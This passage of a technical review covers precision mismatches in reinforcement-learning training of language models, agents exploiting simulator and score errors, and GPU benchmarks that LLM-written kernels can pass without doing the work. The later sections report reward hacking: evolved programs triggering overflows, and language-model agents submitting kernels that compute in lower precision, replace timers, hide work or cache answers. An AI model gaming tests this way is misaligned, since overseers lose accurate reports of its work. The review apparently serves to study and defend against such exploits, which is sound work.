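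According to Qi and colleagues, the usual way of adding these weights to GRPO needs an extra pass through the model, which increases training compute by about 25 percent. The weights also do not close the deployment gap, because they correct the search for the best π, but users still get μ.

### Switching to FP16

In October 2025, Qi and colleagues proposed the simpler remedy of running both programs in FP16. FP16 has finer spacing than BF16, so small differences between the programs are less likely to change a stored result. The researchers argue that fine-tuning does not need BF16's wider range because earlier training has settled how large the model's numbers are.

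BF16 did not make a model worse at answering questions in a test on the 2024 AIME problems. The model, which had 1.5 billion weights, scored 29.9 percent in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in FP32. New answers were then sampled and their probabilities recomputed in a training program. Over whole answers, the mismatch between the sampling and training probabilities was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16, and in BF16 it grew with the length of the answer.

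Qi and colleagues tested training methods on maths problems that the model could already solve some of the time. They had the model attempt each problem in a standard set 40 times and kept the 1,460 that it solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Since the model can already solve all of these, a good training method should bring it close to 100 percent, and they set the pass mark at about 95 percent. They regard failing as strong evidence against a method and passing as weaker evidence for it.

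In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73 percent in one training framework and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. Truncating the importance weights of single tokens raised the peaks to 82 and 88 percent but did not prevent the collapse. Masking the importance weights of whole answers kept training stable, but training was slow and reached only 95 percent. In FP16, training reached 99 percent, and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Even the basic policy gradient in FP16, with no limit on its importance weights, beat every BF16 method.

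In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch between the sampling and training programs grew before the collapse. For some tokens, one program gave a probability near 1 and the other near 0, although both had the same weights. Qi and colleagues suggest monitoring the mismatch as an early warning of collapse. They suspect that something in the optimisation increases it but have not confirmed this.

The best FP16 runs also scored higher on the 2024 AIME problems, at 39 percent compared with 34 percent for the stable BF16 method. Qi and colleagues attribute this difference to the deployment gap. Some of it may instead reflect noisier learning, because the BF16 runs depended on the whole-answer weights.

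FP16 helped with other models too. In BF16, a 3-billion-weight model from the Llama family became unstable after about 150 steps, and a run that trained only a small set of added weights collapsed after about 600. Both were stable in FP16. A 14-billion-weight model also learned faster in FP16 than in BF16, and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights reached higher accuracy in FP16 with each of three algorithms. Qi and colleagues conclude that the precision of BF16 is the root cause of the mismatch.

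### Rounding in the same places

Ke and colleagues kept BF16 and changed where the trainer rounds. They started from the fact that vLLM compiles the model by default and Hugging Face does not. An uncompiled program runs each operation separately and usually stores the result in BF16 before starting the next. A compiler can fuse several operations and keep the numbers between them in FP32.

The table combines their runs with Qi and colleagues' comparison of formats. All these runs trained the same 1.5-billion-weight model on the maths problems from Qi and colleagues' test.

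| Sampler | Trainer | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, compiled | BF16, uncompiled | Collapse | Ke and colleagues |
| BF16, uncompiled | BF16, compiled | Collapse | Ke and colleagues |
| BF16, compiled | BF16, compiled | Stable | Ke and colleagues |
| BF16, uncompiled | BF16, uncompiled | Stable | Ke and colleagues |
| FP32 | BF16 | Stable, but sampling takes nearly three times as long | Qi and colleagues |
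| FP16 | FP16 | Stable | Qi and colleagues |

Ke and colleagues then traced which operations the compiler fuses. They found three places in each layer where the sampler keeps numbers in FP32 but the trainer rounds them. The first is the rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on it. The second is SwiGLU, in which one set of numbers scales another. The third is the step that adds a layer's output to its input and normalises the sum. The researchers rewrote the trainer to keep FP32 in these places too, without changing the sampler or the large matrix multiplications.

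With the default settings, all four models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion weights, first improved and then lost accuracy. None collapsed once all three places matched, and matching RoPE alone also prevented collapse in every run. This added 0.9 to 2 percent to the training computation time and needed no extra memory, while matching all three places added 5 to 11 percent.

These changes removed little of the mismatch. On fixed answers, matching RoPE reduced the KL divergence between the two programs by 22, 3 and 9 percent in the three models measured. The average mismatch is therefore a poor guide to whether training will collapse. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places may disturb the updates more than errors in others. RoPE subtracts one product from another, so cancellation can enlarge the rounding errors there, but whether this explains its importance is untested.

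More precision in the trainer did not always help. Keeping FP32 only in SwiGLU increased the mismatch in two of the three models. Wu and Xu also found that results depend on where a program rounds. They compared two ways of computing attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. In FP32, both methods always gave the same most likely token, but in BF16 they gave different ones on 8 percent of prompts because one method rounds a large table of numbers halfway through.

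An engineer can also remove the mismatch completely by making the sampler and the trainer perform the same operations in the same order. Ke and colleagues did this for comparison, and training was stable, but it gives up much of the speed that people use a separate sampler to get. An engineer could instead compile the trainer as well, but answers of varying length can force recompilation, and two compiled programs can still differ in other ways.

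### Is BF16 the root cause?

NVIDIA researchers independently found the same pattern. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, BF16 training collapsed only when vLLM's compiler was on, and turning it off slowed each step by less than 2 percent. The researchers saw this with two small models on vLLM versions 0.12 to 0.17 and have not tested later versions.

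The experiments suggest that the collapse needs both coarse rounding and two programs that round in different places. Switching to FP16 makes the rounding finer, and aligning the programs makes them round in the same places. Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs may also have combined a compiled sampler with an uncompiled trainer, since that is the default. If so, their results show that FP16 prevents the collapse, but they don't show that BF16 makes it unavoidable.

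The Relax comparison also counts against the stronger claim. With BF16, the 4-billion-weight model ended within 0.03 of the reward it reached with FP16, although the mismatch between sampling and training was almost eight times as large. The model learned faster at first with FP16, reaching a positive reward after about 15 steps instead of the 30 it took with BF16. Relax uses a different sampler and trainer from the studies above, and these two may happen to round more alike. Alternatively, the run may have been too short or too easy to expose the problem.

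Even when the NVIDIA team made the sampling and training programs agree to the last bit, FP16 needed fewer steps than BF16 to reach the same reward, so a smaller mismatch is not the only reason FP16 learns faster. The team attributes the remaining difference to updates too small to change a BF16 weight. After the first round of training, 9.2 percent of the FP16 weights had changed, compared with 1.2 percent of the BF16 weights. The team also simulated formats with BF16's range and 8, 9 or 10 fraction bits. Each extra bit sped up learning, and with 10 bits, the same number as FP16, the model learned as fast as in FP16.

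FP16's narrow range becomes a problem at very large scale. In preliminary runs on a model with 397 billion weights, the same researchers saw frequent overflows. Each overflow wasted a training step and the answers sampled for it. Qi and colleagues had expected such difficulties and consider them solvable.

These studies agree that FP16 brings the sampler and the trainer closer together and that the mismatch can make training collapse, but they disagree about whether preventing this requires giving up BF16. Ke and colleagues also cite work that treats the collapse as a step-size problem and lowers the learning rate when answer length signals that a collapse is coming. Nearly all of the evidence comes from maths problems and Qwen-family models.

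### A lag that importance weights cannot see

Even when the sampler and trainer agree perfectly, both may be running an outdated model, because small updates can accumulate in the FP32 copy of the weights for many steps before they change the BF16 weights. The importance ratio, which compares the sampler's probabilities with the trainer's, doesn't reveal this if the trainer also computes with the BF16 weights, because the ratio stays near 1 however far the FP32 copy has moved.

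*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* measured both differences. The log-probabilities of the sampler and the trainer differed by about 0.01 per token throughout training. The difference between the FP32 copy and the sampler grew to between 0.10 and 0.16 on maths problems and to about 0.45 on logic puzzles. The gradient is still correct for the rounded model, but the update changes the FP32 copy and does not affect the sampler until much later.

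Because of this lag, an engineer who saves the FP32 copy as the finished model may also deploy a model that scores 12 to 50 points lower than the BF16 copy that answered the training questions.

The paper's remedies, stochastic rounding and carrying rounding errors forward, work only if the trainer computes with exactly the same rounded weights as the sampler. When the program carried each rounding error over to the next conversion but the trainer did its own rounding, accuracy fell to zero in all four long runs. The failure was milder when the NVIDIA researchers used stochastic rounding only in the sampler, but the reward still levelled off well below FP16's.

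With the same rounded weights in both programs, the new method was ahead in 18 of 25 matched comparisons, tied in 6 and behind in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. On one kind of logic puzzle, training with ordinary rounding peaked at 57 percent and then fell to 33. Three of the four runs with the new method ended between 62 and 70 percent, but the fourth fell to 34 percent in its last fifteen steps. Many of the paper's other settings had only one run, which is weak evidence. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) shows that tiny floating-point differences can make otherwise identical runs develop differently.

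### The output layer and the choice of experts

An earlier remedy changed only the model's last layer, which computes a score for every possible next token. The developers of MiniMax-M1, a 2025 language model, computed this layer in FP32. BF16 numbers around 20 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a score of that size can change the token's probability by about 6 percent. Using FP32 for this one layer out of dozens removes that error and adds little computation, but the errors from all earlier layers remain. According to Qi and colleagues, two later studies found that computing the last layer in FP32 does not prevent the collapse.

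In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores a set of subnetworks, the experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks. The sampler and trainer then run the token through different weights, which turns a tiny numerical difference into a large one.

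Routing replay prevents this by recording which experts the sampler chose for each token and making the trainer use the same ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a 30-billion-weight model, this reduced the mismatch by about 38 percent. The reward changed in the same way with and without replay, so these runs show no benefit for learning. Ke and colleagues, however, cite a study in which replay stabilised training. The slowdown from replay depends on how the software moves the records. Each step was 32 percent slower in veRL, a widely used framework, and 1.9 percent slower in Relax, which sends the records directly between graphics processors.

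### Sampling in eight bits

Some engineers knowingly accept a larger mismatch to make sampling faster. Sampling can take up most of the training time, and it runs faster with a quantised model, whose weights are stored in eight bits or fewer. When Wu and Xu rounded a model's weights to the 8-bit format E4M3, 11 percent of sampled tokens had a probability ratio more than 0.2 away from 1. A program that divides by the sampler's probability would therefore clip about one token in ten before the first weight update.

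Importance weights are also less effective here. The uncorrected bias was 11.4 percent of the gradient, and weights limited to between 0.8 and 1.2 only halved it, to 5.5 percent. With a BF16 sampler, the same limits left almost no bias. Wider limits would remove more of the bias but add more noise.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to handle this mismatch. FP8-RL, a training system that samples in 8 bits, relies on per-token importance weights. QaRL instead quantises the model in the trainer's forward pass as well, so the trainer computes its probabilities with nearly the same coarse numbers as the sampler. Ke and colleagues note that QaRL still uses importance weights and a modified objective.

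Quantising the trainer makes the true gradient through the rounding step zero almost everywhere, because a rounded weight stays constant while the exact weight moves between two rounding boundaries. Training programs usually get around this by computing the gradient as if the rounding step had changed nothing. The resulting gradient is approximate, and it becomes less accurate as the format gets coarser.

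Quantised sampling makes the router's problem worse in mixture-of-experts models, because coarser numbers change the choice of experts more often. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of failures in reinforcement learning for language models, advises against quantised sampling for these models. The NVIDIA researchers are more optimistic. In early tests on their 397-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, stochastic rounding sped up learning in an 8-bit format, but they have not yet published a detailed comparison.

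## Do agents exploit arithmetic errors in simulators and scores?

An arithmetic error in the simulator where an agent trains, or in the program that computes its score, can raise the agent's reward. Training then favours whatever behaviour triggers the error. Most of the rounding faults described so far, by contrast, slow learning or make it unstable without benefiting the agent.

The best-known cases come from evolutionary search. An evolutionary program starts with many candidate designs, scores each one, and builds the next generation from randomly altered copies of the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in this field. Many are about badly chosen scores, but a few involve faulty arithmetic.

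### A braking force that rolled over to zero

In 1997 the software researcher Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to write programs that brake landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to tape on two drums, and the program controls the drums' brakes. According to *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), the aircraft had to stop within 335 metres, with at most 360,000 newtons of force in the cable and at most 2.8g on the pilot. A simulator computed the forces, and each program received penalty points for exceeding a limit, so a perfect program scored zero.

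Feldt expected the search to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These programs created a force so large that the simulator's calculation overflowed and sometimes rolled over to zero. A force of zero puts no strain on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot, so the most violent stops got the best scores.

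The anecdote's title calls this a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers normally overflow to infinity. Integers wrap around instead, sometimes to exactly zero, so Feldt's simulator may have converted the force to an integer. It may also have divided by an infinite intermediate result, which gives zero too. Lehman and colleagues do not say which operation failed.

They do not describe the repair either, but Feldt's later results suggest the fault was gone. Feldt tested 400 evolved programs on 10,000 simulated landings each, and they failed in ways that make physical sense. With light, fast aircraft they often slightly exceeded the limit for the pilot, and with heavy, fast ones they sometimes ran out of tape. No program exceeded the limit for the cable, so Feldt suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. Given the earlier overflow, a designer would want to check the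 force calculation before buying a weaker cable.

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, an earlier paper on the same system, Feldt (1998) warned that the scoring environment must be free of errors. The environment evaluates every candidate, so a single error there can mislead the whole search.

### Free energy from a coarse time step

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks to walk, jump and swim. Some of the swimmers moved at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's use of Euler's method, which was accurate enough for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast.

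Euler's method divides time into steps of length h and assumes that speed and force stay constant during each step. The simplest example is a weight on a spring without friction. If the weight and the stiffness are both 1, x is the distance from rest and v is the speed, the program computes

x_new = x + h · v

v_new = v − h · x

The energy is (x² + v²)/2, and in reality it never changes. Suppose the spring starts at x = 1 with no speed, and h is 0.1. After one step x is still 1, because the speed was zero at the start of the step, but v is already −0.1. The weight has gained speed without moving, and the energy has risen from 0.5 to 0.505. Squaring and adding the two equations shows that this happens at every step:

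x_new² + v_new² = (1 + h²)(x² + v²)

For a spring that swings ten times as fast, the factor is 1 + 100h². The table gives the energy after ten seconds as a multiple of the starting energy. The correct value is always 1.

| Time step (seconds) | Slow spring | Spring ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.70 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 21,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 2.72 |

With a step of 0.01, the slow spring gains about 11 percent, which a researcher might never notice, while the fast one gains a factor of 21,000. A swimming creature is more complicated than a spring, and water slows it, but the errors in simulating it also grow with how much its motion changes within one step. That would explain why twitching helped but slow strokes did not.

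This error comes from treating continuous time as a series of steps, and rounding adds almost nothing to it. Exact arithmetic gives the same table, so storing the numbers in FP64 would not help.

Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a different fault, in the simulator's collision code. If two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, the simulator threw the creature into the air. After Sims fixed these faults, the search found many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

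### Small bodies and large time steps

Creatures in Sims's simulator could exploit the time step but not change it. Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots, made of small cells, in a simulator that set the time step based on the robot's body. It saved computing time by using large steps for robots with few cells, and used small steps for robots with many cells, which it treated as less stable.

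The search produced robots with only a few cells. During a large time step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed them out with an upward force, and the robots vibrated across the ground by repeating this.

The step size strongly affects how much energy the robot can gain. A cell that falls at 1 metre per second can sink up to 1 centimetre during a step of 0.01 seconds. If the upward force grows in proportion to the depth, like that of a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth. A step ten times as long therefore allows ten times the depth and a hundred times the energy, none of which the robot had to supply.

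Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum number of cells, and changed the formula for the time step. Lehman and colleagues report no further exploits after these changes. The system also produced more natural gaits, including one like an inchworm's and one like a horse's gallop.

### Game scores that roll over or stop

In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter resets at 1,000,000, which produces a huge negative reward. An agent trained on raw rewards therefore gets the most reward if it stops scoring just before the reset. Avoiding the arithmetic error in this way makes it play worse.

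The reset can also make a good agent look bad. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, saw their agent's score on Asterix climb to a million and then collapse to seemingly random values. The agent was playing almost perfectly and passing a million many times per game. An agent that scores 1,100,000 points ends with a recorded score of 100,000, below that of a weaker agent that scores 900,000. They found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. They never saw a reward below −1,000 in normal play in any of 61 games, so they recommend flagging any such reward and ignoring it if it comes from a reset.

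*Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists an agent that scored 999,999 on Asterix and counts this as below the human record of 1,000,000. Since 999,999 is the largest number a six-digit counter can show, the one-point gap is probably due to the counter rather than the agent's skill.

Limits on playing time can hide differences between agents too. Many researchers stopped each game after 30 minutes, and on Atlantis and Video Pinball several leading agents had almost the same score because they all survived until the time limit. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, the number of games in which their best agent beat the human world record rose from one to four. Removing it also exposed a fault in BattleZone, which sometimes froze, and even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. The team therefore ended any game that gave no reward for five minutes.

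The most famous case of a counter rolling over is Q\*bert, but the agent's high score came from a bug in the game's rules, not from the rollover. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used evolutionary search to train a network to play this game, in which the player hops between platforms. After the agent completed the first level in a certain way, the game did not move on to the next. The platforms blinked, and the agent collected close to a million points before the time limit. Lehman and colleagues add that the game's own counter only goes up to 99,999 and rolled over many times, so the training program evidently kept the full total.

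The exploit was also unreliable. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games with slightly different starts, so its average of 263,242 points is not typical of either the low-scoring or the high-scoring games.

### Newer simulators and real hardware

Reinforcement learning agents also exploit faults in simulators, though most of the documented faults are not arithmetic. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes a 2020 experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. At first the playing field had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the field and added a penalty for leaving it.

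The agents then found other faults. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that made the ramps pass through the wall, so the seekers could not use them. Seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground.

The disappearing ramps resemble Cheney's sinking robots, since in both cases one solid object passed through another. But the accounts do not show whether a large time step caused the ramps to do this in MuJoCo. Riding on boxes did not involve numerical error, because the simulator correctly applied a rule that its designers had not thought through.

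When the simulator is a neural network, its approximation errors can be much larger than those of Euler's method. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a network to imitate the video game Doom and then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in ways that made the monsters' fireballs fade away or never appear. A policy that relies on such errors fails in the real game, where fireballs do not behave this way.

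A score can also go wrong without a simulator. In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved a physical circuit meant to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They scored the signal over only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles. One circuit got a nearly perfect score by picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves were steady enough over that short time, but an oscilloscope showed that the signal's frequency fluctuated rapidly.

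### Why search finds errors it knows nothing about

None of these programs needed knowledge of the error. Each run in Feldt's published experiments scored 1,000 programs in each of 200 generations. If one program in 100,000 triggered an overflow, about two per run would do so by chance.

Selection then multiplies them. Feldt's system chose each parent by drawing five programs at random and taking the best, so a single program with a perfect score would have about 5 copies in the next generation and 25 in the one after. If random changes left the copies intact, they would make up about 96 percent of the population after five generations.

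Reinforcement learning works similarly, since its updates favour whatever behaviour earned a high reward, whether through skill or an overflow. The agent must first encounter the error, so errors that require a long, exact sequence of actions are harder to find. The same process can favour a program that passes a numerical test only because the test's tolerance is too loose.

Solutions that exploit errors can also score higher than real ones, because physics limits the real ones. A swimming creature that obeys the simulated physics can go only as fast as its joints can push it, while one that exploits integration errors can keep gaining energy.

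### How common are such exploits?

The anecdotes prove that search can exploit arithmetic errors, but they don't show how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories on mailing lists and chose the best of 90 submissions. Nobody counted the experiments in which a simulator had a similar error and the search never found it. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers as one way to measure how often such surprises occur.

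The true rate could also be higher than the stories suggest. Feldt became suspicious because his programs became nearly perfect too quickly, and Sims could see his creatures twitch. An exploit that improved a score by 5 percent might have gone unnoticed. Researchers who do notice a bug usually fix it and publish only the final experiment.

The accounts of Sims's and Feldt's experiments appeared about two decades after the events. Both men are co-authors of the collection, so the accounts are first-hand, but they don't include the code or numbers needed to reproduce the errors. The clear arithmetic cases also come from evolutionary search, so they are weak evidence about how often today's reinforcement learning agents would find similar errors.

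### Repairs and what followed

The table includes two faults that were not clearly arithmetic, because they show how new exploits can follow a repair. In the carbon experiment, a program searching for low-energy arrangements of atoms put all the atoms at the same point.

| Case | Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Fixed the simulator | Realistic ways of moving |
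| Cheney's vibrating robots | More damping, larger bodies, new formula for the time step | No new exploit reported |
| Score reset in Asterix | Flag and ignore huge negative rewards | No new exploit reported |
| Hide-and-seek on an endless field | Walls and a penalty for leaving | Ramps pushed through walls, riding on boxes |
| Carbon atoms at a single point | Ruled out overlapping atoms | Results that broke another physical law |

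A small change to Euler's method greatly reduces the energy gained through integration errors. If the program updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to update the position, the energy of the slow spring stays within about 5 percent of its starting value at h = 0.1, however long the simulation runs. At the same step size, however, a spring more than 20 times as fast still gains energy without limit, so a search could find an exploit there.

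A smaller step reduces the error with either method but takes more computing time, which Cheney's simulator was meant to save. Rounding also limits how small the step can be. In FP32, numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart. If an object 1,000 metres from the origin moves at 0.01 metres per second and the step is 0.001 seconds, each step should add 0.00001 metres. The sum rounds back to the old position, so the object never moves.

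To catch overflows, a range check has to run before the numbers roll over. A check on Feldt's final force would have accepted zero because zero is within the limits. Every ordinary greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that penalises forces above 360,000 lets NaN through, while a rule that accepts only forces of at most 360,000 rejects it.

Checking a simulator's output against a conservation law can catch errors that range checks miss. A 10-tonne aircraft landing at 50 metres per second has 12.5 million joules of kinetic energy, so stopping it in 250 metres takes an average force of 50,000 newtons. If the output shows the aircraft stopping in that distance with almost no force, the calculation is wrong.

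*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) points out that no set of checks covers every case, because nobody can test a simulator on every input in advance. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly. A video would have shown at once that Cheney's robots were vibrating, even though their scores looked like progress.

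## Can a program pass a numerical test without doing the work?

Language models now write programs for graphics processors (GPUs) that compute a known function faster than existing software. An automatic test compares each program's output with a reference answer, and if the difference is within a chosen limit, the program's score depends only on its speed. If the limit is too loose, a fast program that gives wrong answers can outscore every correct one.

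### Why numerical tests need a tolerance

Two correct programs can round differently, as the sampling and training programs do, so a test that required an exact match would reject most correct programs. Tests therefore usually accept an output if every number in it satisfies

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance, which is the same for every number, and rtol is the relative tolerance, which allows larger errors in larger numbers. If both are 0.01, the test allows an error of 1.01 when the reference is 100 and 0.01 when it is 0.

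A numerical test can determine a reward. In *MKEvolve*, Yoo, Saha and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite GPU programs over many rounds. A program that fails the test gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, the reward is the program's speed relative to code from the compiler in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The system searches for better programs without changing the model's weights, but the researchers cite other projects, such as Kevin, that use reinforcement learning to train models to write correct and fast programs. They add that training models to write in Triton, a language for GPU programs, often leads to reward hacking.

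### When all zeros pass

KernelBench is a standard set of GPU programming problems. Its test uses absolute and relative tolerances of 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for the 16-bit formats. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) examined 60 of the problems. On four of them, a program that returns only zeros passes at BF16, because every correct output is smaller than the tolerance.

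| Problem | Largest correct output | Zeros pass in FP32 | Zeros pass in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius normalisation | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| L2 normalisation | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. In this problem each row has 393,216 numbers, so a correct output is about 0.0000025, or one four-thousandth of the BF16 tolerance.

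Two wrong programs passed this test. One divided each row into chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately, so it never computed a total for the whole row. Each of the 384 chunks summed to 1, so the row summed to 384 instead of 1. The outputs were about 384 times too large, but they were only roughly 0.001, well below the tolerance. The program's measured speed-up of 1.741× looked plausible because the real speed-ups in the study had a median of 1.235× and a maximum of 3.057×. Agarwal and colleagues considered it their best result for two days. This program would have failed the test at the FP32 tolerance, but an output of all zeros would still have passed.

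The other program wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and scored 283×. The researchers investigated because no correct program could be that fast. Softmax has to read 1.6 billion numbers here and write as many, a total of about 6.4 gigabytes in BF16. Their GPU can move 1.5 terabytes per second, so this takes at least 4 milliseconds. KernelBench's separate check for cheating did not flag either program, because it looks for calls to existing libraries and neither program made any.

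The researchers sampled programs from language models without training the models on the programs' scores, and two wrong programs happened to pass. Neither program therefore shows that a model learned to exploit the test. Training on these scores could make such accidents more common. If seven correct programs in a group each score 1.2× and a wrong one scores 283×, group normalisation gives the correct ones negative advantages, so the update would make them less likely.

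The flaw is easy to reproduce by accident. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 problems of their own for recommendation systems, and in one of them the largest correct output was 0.0125, barely above the BF16 tolerance. They changed the starting values so that the largest output in every problem was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

### Computing in fewer bits than required

A program can also do the right calculation in a lower-precision format than the problem specifies. If it computes in FP16 and converts the result to FP32 at the end, it runs faster, and the output has the required type but not the required accuracy.

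KernelBench's FP32 tolerance would allow many programs that use FP16 instead of FP32 to pass. For outputs up to 0.5, rounding an accurate result to FP16 changes it by at most 0.00012, which is always within the allowed error. A program that computes in FP16 throughout adds more error, but it may still pass if the outputs are small.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA counted this exploit when they built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 GPU problems. They let several language-model agents work on each problem for several rounds, and in each new round the agents could start from valid programs from earlier rounds. Unlike the sampling in the KernelBench study, this put pressure on the agents to find faster programs. As in that study, nobody trained the models on the scores.

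The researchers rejected 589 of roughly 4,000 submissions, or 14.5 percent. Computing in lower precision was the most common exploit, used by 259 programs (6.4 percent). Another 134 replaced the functions that measure time, 100 hid work where the timer did not record it, and 67 saved the correct answer during the test and returned it during the timed runs.

The main defence against lower precision was a tighter tolerance for each problem. The researchers ran the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, recorded the absolute tolerance it needed, and multiplied this by 1.25. The test also rejects an output of all zeros unless the reference output is trivial too. Other checks test for tampering while the program runs, and a language model reads the code of every submission before it runs. The published counts combine all these checks, so they do not show how many of the 259 programs a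 tolerance alone would have caught.

Lin and colleagues allow a program to compute in fewer than 32 bits if its inputs and outputs have the same type and it meets the tight tolerance, because some problems do not need all 32. The tolerance is therefore part of the specification, and a designer who wants FP32 accuracy has to set one that FP16 cannot meet.

The benchmark also estimates the shortest time the hardware could take to do each calculation. A program that runs faster than this triggers a review, which would have exposed the 283× softmax but not the one that scored 1.741×.

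### Correct programs that fail

Tolerances can also be so tight that they reject correct programs. When Shi tested correct programs from Liger-Kernel, a library for training language models, PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24 percent of the runs. They also rejected every run of two correct programs from vLLM.

Often the error was in the reference result. In one case the Liger program returned 0.00146484, and a 64-bit calculation gave 0.00146491. But the test compared Liger's result with PyTorch's BF16 result, which was 0.0018158. The defaults for BF16 are an atol of 0.00001 and an rtol of 0.016, so the test allowed a difference of about 0.00004. The actual difference was 0.00035, so the test rejected the Liger program even though its result was more accurate than PyTorch's.

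Developers who run into such failures can loosen the test. Shi searched the histories of 11 software libraries for changes to tolerances, and estimates that developers loosened them about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One Liger test allows an absolute error of 10,000. A vLLM test that set both tolerances to 0.5 and compared only a small part of the output missed a fault that made the program read the wrong place in memory.

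### Why one tolerance cannot fit every input

A 64-bit reference removes the reference's own rounding error, but the correct program's error still depends on its inputs. Suppose a program stores two intermediate results in BF16 and subtracts one from the other. If they are 1,000 and 999, BF16 stores both as 1,000, and the program returns 0 instead of 1. To accept this result, a test needs an absolute tolerance of at least 1. But if the intermediate results are 0.5 and 0.4, the correct difference is 0.1, and a tolerance of 1 accepts 0, 1 or −0.9. A relative tolerance does not help with cancellation, because it shrinks along with the result.

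The same trade-off appears in real programs. For one step in training a normalisation layer, Shi found that correct programs needed tolerances of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on inputs very close to zero. A single tolerance that accepts correct programs on both kinds of input is therefore 20 times looser than necessary on ordinary inputs.

The right tolerance also depends on the type of calculation. Yoo and colleagues measured BF16 errors of at most 0.00003 in a softmax and up to 0.5 in a matrix multiplication. They then tested two whole blocks of a language model. With a tolerance of 0.01, the test accepted every correct output of the attention block but missed two of five planted faults. With the same tolerance, it rejected every correct output of the other block.

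### Scale-free errors and invariants

Agarwal and colleagues replaced KernelBench's rule with measures that do not depend on the size of the output. One divides the overall error by the overall size of the reference:

√(Σ(output − reference)²) / √(Σ reference²)

An output of all zeros has a relative error of 1, however small the correct numbers are, so it exceeds the limit of 0.02. A second measure divides the largest single error by the largest reference value and has a limit of 0.05.

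These measures work only if the large numbers in an output are the ones that matter. If a row of softmax output contains one value of 0.99 and a thousand values of 0.00001, a program could set the small ones to zero and pass both. A designer who cares about the small values, for example because a later step takes their logarithms, needs another check.

Dividing each error by its own reference value would make errors in small numbers count, but the result can be huge when the reference value is near zero. In one version of their software, Agarwal and colleagues used relative errors and replaced any divisor below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹². Three correct convolutions, a standard image-processing operation, then appeared to have relative errors of 10¹¹. An error of 0.1 would produce that figure if the correct answer were zero.

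They also check what fraction of the output the program has written, and test invariants, which are properties that every correct output has. For example, each row of a softmax must sum to 1. They write that any one of their three checks catches both wrong programs, but this seems too strong for the check on the fraction written. The chunked softmax could only reach a row sum of 384 by filling in all 384 chunks, so it would pass that check. The invariant catches both programs, because their rows sum to 384 and 0.0026 instead of 1.

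Many operations have no invariant to check, and passing an invariant check doesn't prove that a program is correct. A program that ignores its input and writes 1/393,216 everywhere satisfies the invariant that rows sum to 1, and it also passes KernelBench's tolerance. The scale-free measures would reject it, because the largest correct values are about 0.000004 and it writes 0.0000025. Agarwal and colleagues say that a program cannot satisfy invariants by accident, which is reasonable for programs that were not selected for passing the test. A model trained on the test result may find the constant answer, so it is safer to add an invariant check to a numerical comparison than to replace the comparison with one.

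### Tolerances from measured errors

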